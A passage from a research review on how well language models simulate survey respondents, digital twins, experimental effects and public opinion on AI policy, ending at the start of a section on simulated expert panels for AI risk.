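Adding facts to the persona improved the models' average score on the audit's index, though not at every step. The score was about 0.52 with no profile, 0.67 with gender and age, 0.61 with job level and education added, and 0.70 with the full profile. The index covers several properties besides spread, so these scores do not isolate the effect on under-dispersion. Responses from digital twins, which use far more information about each person, also vary too little, as do those from simulated experts.

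**Instruction tuning** is the suspected cause with the most direct evidence. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* found that post-training removed about half of the spread in answers. The reason is less clear. Zhang and colleagues suggest that human raters avoid extremes, and that models learn to do the same when developers train them on human preferences. They did not test this, which would require comparing a model before and after that training.

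Asking for one best answer removes variation that a model may have represented correctly, as Verasight's 2025 polls illustrated. Repeating the prompt does not always restore that variation. Wightman and colleagues asked each question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer every time on 73% of the questions. Averaging the answers of different models reduces variation further. When the audit averaged all 37 models' answers for each employee, the result scored 0.56 on its index, lower than any individual model.

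### Ways to recover the spread

Researchers could in principle avoid the problem by reading the model's probability for every answer option, but Ahnert and colleagues advise against it. In their comparison, first-token probabilities matched the distribution of votes within groups fairly well for the 2016 American election but badly for two German elections. They suggest that instruction tuning makes these probabilities less meaningful, though they tested no base models.

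Having the model state percentages, rather than using its first-token probabilities, reduced the total variation distance from the human distribution by 0.22 for the 2017 German election and 0.30 for the 2025 one. The two methods did not differ significantly for the American election.

The survey most relevant to ratings used a five-point scale for seven questions about social and cultural change. Asking the model to state percentages reduced the error by 0.016, from about 0.07, while forcing it to pick one option increased the error by 0.012. This fits the idea that asking for a single answer loses information. But on the German elections, forced choice also did much better than first-token probabilities, so asking for one answer is not always the main problem.

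When the model answered freely and then sorted its own text into one of the options, the error fell by 0.17 and 0.31 on the German elections, rose by 0.07 on the American one, and did not change significantly on the five-point questions. This method also takes far more computing than the others.

Instructions alone have helped little. The audit found that neither a warning about bias nor examples of real people's complete answers closed the gap with human data. In Jo and colleagues' study, a more detailed scoring guide did not make the models less sensitive to the choice of scale.

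Researchers could also reverse the shrinkage afterwards:

true value = (rating − (1 − w) × middle) ÷ w

With w = 0.7 and a middle of 5, the formula turns the 2.2 back into a 1. Estimating w would require human ratings, and the formula cannot restore distinctions that the model never made. If GPT-5 gives a 4 to both a good clock and an accurate one, any correction based on those ratings will also score them equally.

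### When answers overshoot

Stretching the answers would also be a mistake where a model already exaggerates. In *Tastes without distinction*, three models answered as participants in a 2012 American survey that asked whether they liked each of 17 kinds of music. Real people liked 24% of the genres on average, while the simulated people liked 40% to 46%, depending on the model.

Folk music appealed to 19% of people but to 82% of the respondents simulated by GPT-4.1. Classic rock appealed to 51% of people and 96% of simulated respondents. A pull toward the middle could have raised the folk figure toward 50%, but could not have raised it past 50% to 82%. The simulated respondents did not favor every genre more than people did, since reggae appealed to only 7% of them, compared with 16% of people.

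The models also got the links between tastes wrong. The average link between two genres was nearly right, at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.26 among people. But the strongly linked pairs in the simulation were mostly different from those among people, and the two sets of links had a correlation of only 0.06. For example, the link between liking country and liking bluegrass was 0.33 among people but 0.80 in the simulation, while the link between blues and classic rock fell from 0.40 to 0.04.

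If a researcher assumed that all simulated answers shrink toward the middle, and corrected for this with w = 0.7 and a middle of 50%, the estimate for folk music would rise from 82% to 96%.

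## Digital twins of real people, tested on new studies

A persona prompt that lists someone's age, party and job leaves out most of what makes their answers differ from a neighbour's. Digital twins are built from a person's own interview or earlier answers, which are supposed to supply the missing information. Researchers can test each twin by asking it and the person the same new questions and comparing their answers.

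### Two hours of interview per person

The best-known success comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and their views on society. The participants then completed the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family. They also completed a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

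In the first version of the paper, the twins scored 85% on the GSS. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this is a share of the test-retest ceiling, meaning the twins' agreement with the people they model divided by those people's agreement with their own answers from two weeks earlier.

Twins given only demographic information scored about 70% on the same measure. The 2026 revision of the paper, which replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, gives the raw figures for the newer twins. The last column of the table shows each of these figures divided by 79.5%.

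| Source of the answers | Agreement with the person | Share of retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer requires no information about any individual, yet it reaches 75% of the ceiling set by the retest, so it makes more sense to measure improvement from that baseline. The interview closes half of the gap between the baseline and the retest, and the interview and survey answers together close two thirds.

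This is still a strong result, because the best twins did as well as a conventional statistical model trained on other participants' answers to the same question, without seeing anybody's answers to it. That model agreed with people 72.6% of the time. Park and colleagues had removed 27 GSS questions that nearly duplicated something in the interview. They estimate that participants directly stated the answer to about one in ten of the scored questions in their interviews, and gave some basis for inferring it for roughly another four in ten. Much of the interview was dispensable, since deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered agreement only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

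The twins did much worse at the economic games, in which players decide, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' choices were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, depending on the information they were given about the person. Using the average choice as the prediction for every person gave an error of 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Neither interviews nor survey answers helped. The GSS asks about attitudes, which people also discuss in interviews, but how people describe themselves may reveal little about what they do when money is at stake.

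Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before founding the company, and revised the paper afterwards.

### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues tested twins on questions less closely related to the material used to build them. They used the Twin-2K-500 dataset, whose participants had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. The first twins built from this dataset had seemed about as good as Park's. Their accuracy was 72%, or 88% of what people achieved when retested, which implies that people scored about 82%.

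For the new test, a team of 23 researchers designed 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects including luxury goods, privacy, misinformation and hiring by algorithm. In all, 1,784 of the original participants took part, and GPT-4.1, acting as each person's twin, answered the same questions.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
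| None, model's answers | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers, including the demographic facts | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 82% retest figure comes from the older questions, so it is only a rough guide to the highest accuracy possible in the new studies. The comparison with simpler personas is more informative. Giving the model more than 500 of a person's answers, instead of 14 demographic facts, raised accuracy by 0.002, which could easily be chance.

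The correlation improved more clearly and was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. But it was still only 0.197, so the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the variation between people (0.197 squared). The twins' answers also varied less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

Peng and colleagues then tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, as well as a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the Twin-2K-500 data. The best combination was the original GPT-4.1 with temperature set to 0, which raised the correlation to 0.232 and accuracy to 0.752.

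### Better ranking without better accuracy

The extra information improved the correlation but not the accuracy. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two people of similar background who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Twins given only demographics might answer 3 for both, which is one point off each time. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which is also one point off each time but puts the two people in the right order. On the real version of this question, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

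There is also a more general reason. Suppose a researcher rescales a set of predictions so that they fit people's answers as closely as possible. The typical error that remains (the root mean square) is:

error = √(1 − r²) × standard deviation of people's answers

With a correlation of 0.145, the error is 98.9% of the standard deviation, and with 0.197 it is 98.0%. Raising the correlation by a third removes less than 1% of the error. Halving the error would require a correlation of 0.87. The real twins' predictions were not rescaled in this way, so errors in their average answers added to this error.

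A company deciding which customers to contact first could get some use out of such twins, since it only needs to rank its customers. To predict whether a particular customer will buy, it would do about as well using her demographics instead.

### What the twins are worth in human answers

Peng and colleagues also express the twins' performance as an equivalent number of human participants. The twins' average answer to a question typically differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations, a squared error of 0.12 of the variance. The average of n randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of 1/n of the variance, which is 0.10 for ten people. By this measure, the average of all the twins is about as accurate as the average of ten people.

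Strictly, 0.12 corresponds to eight people, and even eight is slightly too high, because squaring the average gap gives a smaller number than averaging the squared gaps. A pollster can improve on a sample of ten people by asking a hundred, but adding twins does little, for the same reason that Verasight's synthetic polls hardly improved with more simulated people.

To benchmark the correlation, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model for each outcome, using the same personal information the twins received plus some participants' actual answers to the new question. The model needed answers from about 180 participants to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy. The figures of ten and 180 people measure very different things. Actually surveying 180 people would give a far better estimate of the average answer than the twins do.

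The conventional model's correlation stayed below 0.29 even with 650 participants to learn from, which also shows how hard the task was. The language model therefore made fairly good use of the information it had, and the 500 answers contain little about things like whether someone will share a particular news story. That may explain most of the contrast with Park and colleagues' results, since their interviews and surveys covered much the same topics as the GSS.

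The equivalent number of participants also depends heavily on the question. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) used personas built from an American household survey and found that a model's predictions were equivalent to about 20 human observations for hourly wages and about 600 for home ownership.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues looked for patterns in the errors and named five distortions: insufficient individuation, stereotyping, representation bias, ideological biases and hyper-rationality.

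**Insufficient individuation** means that twins resemble the underlying model too much and the individual too little. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers differed on average by 0.252 from the real people's answers, by 0.175 from those of a twin with no personal information, and by 0.132 from those of twins with demographics only. Peng and colleagues take the closeness to the demographics-only twins as a sign of **stereotyping**. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because a sensible predictor with little useful information should stay near a general guess, and some of this pattern would therefore appear even without a bias toward stereotypes.

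In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured stereotyping more directly, in simulated respondents given only demographics. Political leaning explained up to 67% of the variation in confidence in banks among the simulated Americans, compared with about 1.5% among real ones. In their hypothetical example, a company using such answers to decide which group to target would have picked the wrong group half of the time on American questions.

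Richer information can reduce both problems. Park and colleagues repeated the individuation test with Claude Opus 5.5 on GSS questions. Twins given only demographics agreed with a generic twin 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. Twins given interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic twin 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time. Their answers also had 87% of the human standard deviation, compared with 70% for the demographics-only twins.

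**Representation bias** means twins are more accurate for some groups than for others. In the mega-study, they were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. The result for moderates could partly come from the low spread of twins' answers, since a twin that avoids extreme answers will be closest to people who also avoid them. Some groups are also harder to predict because their own answers are less stable. Park and colleagues found accuracy gaps of under three points by education and income for their best twins, and people's own consistency varied at least as much between these groups.

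The twins showed **ideological biases** that few people would think to check for. They trusted others more than the people they were modelled on did, were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, were more accepting of algorithmic hiring, and saw targeted advertising as less intrusive. A company that used twins to test public reaction to a new hiring algorithm would therefore have overestimated how favourable that reaction would be.

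**Hyper-rationality** includes knowing too much, like the simulated crowds who all knew the melting point of aluminium. Twins also chose more rationally than people. They did not show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular, or the compromise effect, in which people favour the middle option. Hyper-rationality was the only distortion that richer information did not reduce in Park and colleagues' tests. In the economic games, their best twins' choices were as close to the money-maximising ones as the choices of twins given only demographics.

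### Groups instead of individuals

Many researchers want to know how a group's answers are distributed and don't need to predict individuals. Hu and colleagues test how well models predict these group distributions in SimBench, where the best model scored 40.8 out of 100. Models did worst on groups defined by religion or ideology.

Larger models scored higher, though each further gain required multiplying the model's size. Letting models reason for longer before answering did not help. Across models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. That correlation comes partly from comparing very small models with very large ones, so the large gains on such tests since 2025 don't necessarily mean that models have become much better at simulation. Balog and Bakken found that more capable models were, if anything, worse at imitating schoolchildren.

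More recent evidence is moderately encouraging. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested whether models could predict which way a group's answers differ from the rest, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. Claude Opus 5 scored 83% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81%, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. A specialised system small enough to run on a laptop scored 84%.

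### Predicting what an experiment will find

Experimenters usually want to know how much a treatment changes the average answer, and twins have a mixed record of predicting this. By Peng and colleagues' count, the original Twin-2K-500 twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people. In the mega-study, twins showed a strong default effect (the tendency to stay with a preselected option) in a famous published experiment but none in a new one, probably because the published experiment was in the model's training data.

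Experts could not reliably predict where the twins would go wrong. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mainly academics and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments. The effect in people fell within the uncertainty range of the experts' predictions in all five, but the twins' effect fell outside it in three.

Simulations of the general public have done much better at a related task, predicting which treatments have larger effects than others. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covers 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as a cross-section of Americans in each condition, then subtracted the average answer in one condition from that in the other. The predicted effects had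 a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found much the same in a single large experiment, where the correlation was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for 119 experts, but only 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

Hewitt and colleagues' final paper, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), addresses leakage. Correlations remained high for studies that had not been published or posted online by the end of GPT-4's training data. They were lower in a second set of 15 megastudies, large experiments that test many treatments at once, but expert forecasters did no better. Treatments in a megastudy usually share a goal, such as getting people to exercise, so they probably differ more subtly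 than treatments from unrelated experiments.

### Why effects are easier to predict than people

Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 10, their ratings have a standard deviation of 2, and a message raises everyone's rating by 0.4. In an experiment where half of the people see the message, it explains only about 1% of the variation in ratings. The other 99% comes from differences between individuals, which a model given a short persona can hardly predict. A simulation could fail to predict who will give a high rating and still predict the 0.4 correctly, because individual differences average out within each condition. An error that shifts every rating equally also cancels out when the conditions are compared.

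Political scientists have found a similar result with human samples. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) describes research on convenience samples, such as people recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. These people often differ from the general public in age, education and politics, yet experiments on them often produce treatment effects similar to those in the general public. The effects are similar when a treatment affects different kinds of people in about the same way, but a sample of students will miss the effect of a message that persuades only the elderly.

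The same limit shows up in simulations. In Cui, Li and Zhou's *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), the models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions. In an interaction, the effect of one factor depends on another, as when a price cut attracts new customers but not old ones. To reproduce an interaction, a model has to predict how the two effects differ, not just their average.

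A high correlation also does not mean that the predicted effects are the right size. If the real effects of three messages are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, predictions of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 correlate perfectly with them despite being five times too large.

### Why the predicted effects are too large

The effects GPT-4 predicted in Hewitt and colleagues' archive were about twice as large as the real ones, according to a commentary from Queensland University of Technology. Park and colleagues found a much larger exaggeration in their five experiments. The median effect was 8.2 times the human one for twins with only demographics, and 4.9 times for twins with interviews and survey answers. The best twins' effects still had a correlation of 0.92 with the human effects, but with only five experiments, the uncertainty range is about 0.2 to 0.99.

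Low spread causes some of the exaggeration. Researchers often report an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If simulated answers vary too little, d is too large even when the difference between the averages is right. In Park and colleagues' GSS data, answers from twins with demographics had 70% of the human spread. The same shortfall in the experiments would multiply d by 1 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4. That is far less than 8.2, so the difference between the averages must also be too large.

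Several things could explain the exaggerated effects, though none of these studies tests the explanations against one another. A model processes every word of the material, while people taking an online survey may skim past the one sentence that differs between conditions. A model's training data also contains many published experiments, and journals have tended to publish the ones that found large effects. Taking each persona's most likely answer can also exaggerate effects, just as it can exaggerate the gap between parties. If a message raises a typical person's chance of agreeing from 48% to 52%, agreement in the simulation goes from 0% to 100%.

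Digital twins can also show effects that people don't. One of Park and colleagues' experiments tested whether describing someone in dehumanising terms changes people's willingness to harm them. The human effect was close to zero (d = 0.04). Twins given only demographics showed a significant increase in willingness to harm, and twins given survey answers showed a significant decrease. Only the twins given the interview matched people in showing no significant effect.

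Kolluri, Wu and colleagues tried to improve such predictions in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* by training models on 2.9 million individual answers from 210 past experiments. On studies left out of the training data, the predicted distributions of answers were 36% closer to the human ones.

Exaggerated effects are a particular problem for researchers who use a simulation to decide how many people to recruit. The sample size needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. An experiment with a true d of 0.2 needs about 400 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If a simulation gives a d of 0.4, the researcher will recruit about 100 per condition, and the chance of detecting the real effect falls to around 30%.

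## Asking models what the public thinks about AI policy

Politicians deciding how to regulate AI want to know what voters would support, and a poll of simulated respondents can give them numbers within minutes. Very few researchers have compared simulated and human answers on AI policy, so most of the evidence comes from other topics.

### The few direct tests

*The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* describes a way to test models on this kind of question. It comes from the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that promotes democratic control of AI. The test uses the organisation's Global Dialogues, in which thousands of people around the world have discussed AI and answered questions about it. The "digital twins" in the test represent demographic groups, not individuals.

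The tester tells the model who is in a group and how the group answered some of the questions, then asks it to predict the percentages for another question. In the Project's example, the tester tells the model how young urban American women feel about emotional bonds with pets and with fictional characters, and the model predicts how acceptable they find emotional bonds with AI chatbots. The tester compares the prediction with the group's real answers, and checks whether extra information improves the predictions and whether they are equally accurate for all groups.

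Asking for percentages lets the model represent disagreement within a group. But the model gets much more help than in most simulated polls, because it is given the group's real answers to related questions. A good score would show that a model can fill a gap in an existing survey, which is easier than replacing the survey. The score would also need to beat that of Ratto's simple rule, which gives every group the whole sample's answer. The Project introduced the framework without publishing any scores.

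De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, published human and simulated answers to the same questions. They wrote eight statements about trust in language models and had GPT-4 rate them 800 times while playing various Americans. They then gave the statements to 1,000 real Americans and compared the simulated ratings with those of the 521 who had used a language model.

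The simulation results can't show whether GPT-4 can estimate how much people trust AI, because the prompts specified each persona's level of trust. One prompt described a 22-year-old woman with a college degree and a low income who did not trust language models at all. The average trust in the simulation therefore depended on the mix of personas the researchers chose.

The links between answers are more informative. In the simulation, the statement most strongly linked to the others was "I tend to trust LLMs more than other people". Among real people, it ranked fourth of the six statements in the final questionnaire, and a statement about spending time on improving prompts ranked first. De Duro and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training may have biased it toward trusting AI. A simpler explanation is that their prompts stated a level of trust for the personas. If that level drives all of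 a persona's answers, the statement most directly about trust will have the strongest links to the others.

People and GPT-4 also responded differently to the statement "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine." Human answers were spread almost evenly across the five options, each chosen by 17% to 22% of people. De Duro and colleagues suspect that people reacted to the opening words about trust, while GPT-4 responded to the whole sentence. If so, a pollster who tested the statement only on simulated respondents would have missed that it confuses people.

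*Synthetic social data* (Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo, 2025) gives a rough idea of overall accuracy. It compared six models with the World Values Survey on 15 questions about living standards, the economy and democracy in four countries. It also tested whether the models or random samples of the survey's respondents came closer to the full survey's averages. A single respondent came closer than the models 48% of the time, two respondents 61%, and 16 respondents 86%. The human samples had an advantage because they came from the survey used as the correct answer. But most demographic subgroups also beat the models, including some with only three people. None of the questions was about AI, and several were about hardships, such as going without medicine, that are hard to guess from a persona.

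### Does opinion on AI change too fast?

A model's training data ends months before its release, so a simulated poll could miss later changes in public opinion. General attitudes toward AI have been fairly stable, though, even as the field has moved fast. In February 2026, 63% of American adults said that AI was advancing too quickly, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In October, 64% said in an AP-NORC poll that it was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

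Answers to other repeated questions have also changed little. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked the same question about AI in late winter and again in early summer, the most common answer rose from 65% to 68% overall and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. Both changes could be due to chance. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen from 31% to 27% in a year. Support for labelling deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) was 80% in a University of Maryland survey, compared with 83% in 2024.

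A model with slightly old data could therefore do well on such questions by recalling earlier polls. But anyone can look up an earlier poll without a model, and Pew's February figure, used as a forecast for October, would have been off by one point.

New proposals are a bigger problem. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The training data of a model built before then could not include polls about their bill, and Verasight's simulations made some of their largest errors on new questions.

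### A ban that wins and loses in the same survey

A simulation of public opinion on banning superintelligence would have to get a lot right, as polls of humans show. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. It asked about a ban on AI more powerful than today's until research had proved such systems safe, and whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they could show that they could control it.

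| What voters were asked | For the restriction | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban or no regulation? | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Temporary ban or mandatory safety standards? | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Agree that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it? | 82% | 8% | 10% |

Support for the ban fell by 42 points when the alternative changed, but voters' answers were still consistent. They also preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, so their answers give a ranking of standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. The 82% came from a statement that offered no competing policy and mentioned no costs, and people tend to agree with statements like that.

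In other polls, about 68% of voters supported the Sanders and Casar bill (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 2026), and more than half opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In an earlier survey, only 30% thought superhuman AI should never be developed (Transformer, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*).

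All of these results could be accurate, because supporting a pause, opposing a company's plans and wanting a permanent ban are different positions. The wording probably matters more than the pollster, since Pew and AP-NORC got almost identical results from similar questions about the speed of development. The polls on bans can't show which matters more, because each pollster asked a different question.

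Many people also have no settled view. When Pew asked whether AI is advancing too quickly, 16% said they were not sure. In the Annenberg survey, only 1% were unsure, so the share depends on the question and perhaps on how the pollster offers the option. Models rarely give this answer. This matters little for presidential approval, where about 3% of people in Verasight's 2025 poll chose "don't know", according to FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). It matters more for the choice between a ban and no regulation, where 20% were unsure. A simulation that left them out and divided everyone else correctly would put support for the ban at 79% instead of 63%.

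### What a useful simulation would have to reproduce

A simulated version of the AI Policy Institute's survey would have to show the ban winning by 46 points against no regulation and losing by 45 points against mandatory standards. It would have to match the size of these margins as well as their direction, because models often exaggerate how much responses shift when people read something different. The simulation could also be tested on another result from the same survey, in which support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centres with no AI rules to data centres with safety rules.

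The simulation would also have to avoid producing a false partisan divide. In the survey, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans said companies should wait until they can control smarter-than-human AI. The largest party gap was 11 points, on export controls. Differences by age were much larger: 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over.

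Models that rely heavily on party, as those tested by Shor and colleagues did, are poorly suited to simulating public opinion on AI policy. Party, ideology and past vote made presidential approval easy to simulate, but they may explain very little of what people think about AI policy.

A fair test would use proposals that nobody had yet polled. Researchers would publish the simulated results first, then ask real people, using several wordings of each question and a "not sure" option. The simulation would have to be more accurate than a forecast based on the most similar earlier poll, because otherwise a government would do better to use that poll.

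### When the model's maker has a stake in the answer

Instruction tuning could affect how a model simulates opinions about AI. Developers decide how their assistants talk about AI, its risks and the companies that build it, and a persona prompt may not fully override those decisions. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which models assigned to opposing sides of a political debate drifted back toward their default views. In *It's kind of like magic*, Key (2026) notes that training on human feedback moved models' opinions closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans.

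The most relevant evidence comes from Peng and colleagues' digital twins, which were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they copied. Simulations could also be biased against AI. If a developer trains its assistant to take AI risks seriously, the simulated public could be more worried about AI than the real one. Researchers could test whether tuning causes these biases by comparing base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models on questions about AI and about other technologies. If the tuned versions were further from human answers on AI in particular, tuning would be the likely cause.

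**Conflicts of interest** are a separate problem, because AI regulation would restrict the companies whose models would be used to measure public support for it. The public statement that Transformer reported calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific agreement on safety and "strong public buy-in". If a law required that buy-in, estimates of public opinion would help determine when AI companies could resume work on superintelligence.

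A company's interests could affect the results even if it didn't try to rig them. An ordinary decision to make an assistant sound more optimistic about technology could raise simulated support for AI, and a pollster might mistake the change for a shift in public opinion. Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts changed within three months.

Human polls can have interested sponsors too. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published its own survey, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. But a sceptic can pay another pollster to ask different people differently worded questions, whereas rerunning a simulation on the same model repeats whatever bias the model has. Using models from several companies would reduce the influence of any one company, but not of a bias they share, and all of them have an interest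 in how AI is regulated. If a model can be downloaded by anyone, outsiders can at least rerun the same version years later.

None of the studies described here tested whether models' errors favour their developers. Researchers could test this with existing polls by checking whether simulated support for each regulation is usually lower than human support. They should also disclose their links to the industry. OpenAI, for example, co-hosted an event with the Collective Intelligence Project about projects based on Global Dialogues, and one of OpenAI's researchers was a judge. Users of the evaluation framework should know about this, although it is not evidence that OpenAI influenced the framework.

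### Who already uses simulated publics

Key describes a growing market. Aaru, a New York company valued at about a billion dollars, advertises that its simulations help select candidates for office. Prime Radiant, a British company, was developing a tool for a mayoral election that would suggest topics to canvassers street by street. A former Downing Street adviser founded Electric Twin, which sells synthetic audiences. *The Spectator* reported that Morgan McSweeney, then the prime minister's chief of staff, had experimented with synthetic voters.

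One attraction for governments is that a simulation would let them test a policy privately. Ministers often leak a policy to see how people react, and then appear to make a U-turn if they drop it. However, Prime Radiant's co-founder told Key that policymakers had little interest in synthetic data because it lacked credibility.

*Exact Synthetic Populations for Scalable Societal and Market Modeling* (Petit and Pachot, 2025) describes Pollitics, a website that replaces survey panels with simulated people based on official statistics. It accepts only questions with two possible answers, so in a poll on a new AI policy, everyone with no opinion would still have to pick one.

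Established pollsters have been more cautious. Ipsos tested AI personas during a British election campaign and concluded in *Marginal Moments* that the personas were most useful for early creative work. Four of the five personas switched to another party's candidate after reading local candidates' statements. Five personas are too few to prove anything, but few campaigners would expect such statements to sway that large a share of real voters.

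Simulated figures can also circulate without being labelled as simulated. In March 2026, Axios published a statistic about trust in doctors and nurses without at first disclosing that it came from an Aaru simulation. Fabricated polls spread in much the same way. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) reports that a little-known firm, Median Strategies, admitted inventing polls of two prominent races. One poll showed a 23-point lead in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor and had strengthened the widespread belief that the leader was the clear favourite.

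*Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) interviews Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns. She worries about a feedback loop in which politicians could learn from AI what "the public" thinks and then repeat it to voters, who would take it as a description of reality. She adds that human focus groups have never represented the public well either, because they include too few poor people and too many educated, middle-class ones.

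Even an accurate simulation of public opinion would be open to objection. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) points out that public consultation also gives a voice to the people a policy affects. A simulation might correctly predict that 60% of residents would accept a data centre, but the residents would have had no chance to object, ask for changes or raise a problem the planners had missed.

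### Where simulated answers could help

Simulated respondents can answer follow-up questions at any hour, and a wrong answer does little harm if the researcher only wants ideas. Novelli and colleagues try to define when such use is reasonable. Their rules are for political parties that want to simulate focus groups, small discussions in which researchers watch how people respond to an issue and to one another.

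Novelli and colleagues first ask what the group is for. They rule out simulation altogether if a party wants to learn how voters form their views through discussion, because models tend to be too agreeable and to leave out minority views. If the party wants to compare messages or test a plan, the requirements depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do.

| Use of the results | What Novelli and colleagues require |
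|---|---|
| Internal brainstorming | Personas invented in a prompt are acceptable |
| Limited decisions that are easy to reverse | Personas based on data about real people, preferably corrected with some human answers |
| Decisions with wide or costly effects, such as paid advertising | Simulations corrected with human answers, followed by human groups or experiments before anyone acts |

In their hypothetical example, a party uses simulated swing voters to choose among three messages. The simulation ranks message A first, but real focus groups respond more strongly to message B and have different doubts about A. The simulation still saves some effort by showing that the third message interests almost no one.

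Because simulations are cheap, a faction within a party can also easily keep running them until it gets the result it wants, which Novelli and colleagues call "results shopping". They recommend that parties document each simulation, have one team commission it and another interpret it, and let an internal critic demand another simulation or a human focus group. They also recommend an outside audit for high-stakes uses. They say parties should never present simulated results as public opinion, and should never use simulations to discourage people from voting, refine disinformation or design attacks aimed at another party's voters.

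Novelli and colleagues have not tested whether parties that follow these proposed rules make better decisions. The rules also assume that personas based on more data will be more reliable, but hundreds of extra answers made Peng and colleagues' twins barely more accurate. Simulation also saves the least money when the stakes are highest, because the party still has to pay for human research.

Under the rules, an official drafting a survey about banning superintelligence could use simulated respondents to suggest objections to the ban, different meanings of "superintelligence" and alternatives that the questionnaire had left out. The official would ignore the simulated respondents' percentages and put several versions of the question to real people. A legislator deciding whether to vote for the ban would need those people's answers, including the share who were not sure.

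## Simulated expert panels for AI risk

Governments and AI developers also need to know how much harm an AI system could do. Nobody can look this up, so risk analysts ask experts to estimate it. Few people understand both AI and the field at risk, and their time is expensive, so some analysts have begun to simulate them with language models.

A simulated voter should make the same mistakes as a real voter. But an analyst estimating a risk would welcome a simulated expert panel that was more accurate than a human one. She has no easy way to check whether it is.

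### Why the numbers come from judgment

American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. Some risk analysts want similar limits for AI, and for that they need numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks into four factors and multiply them:

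expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

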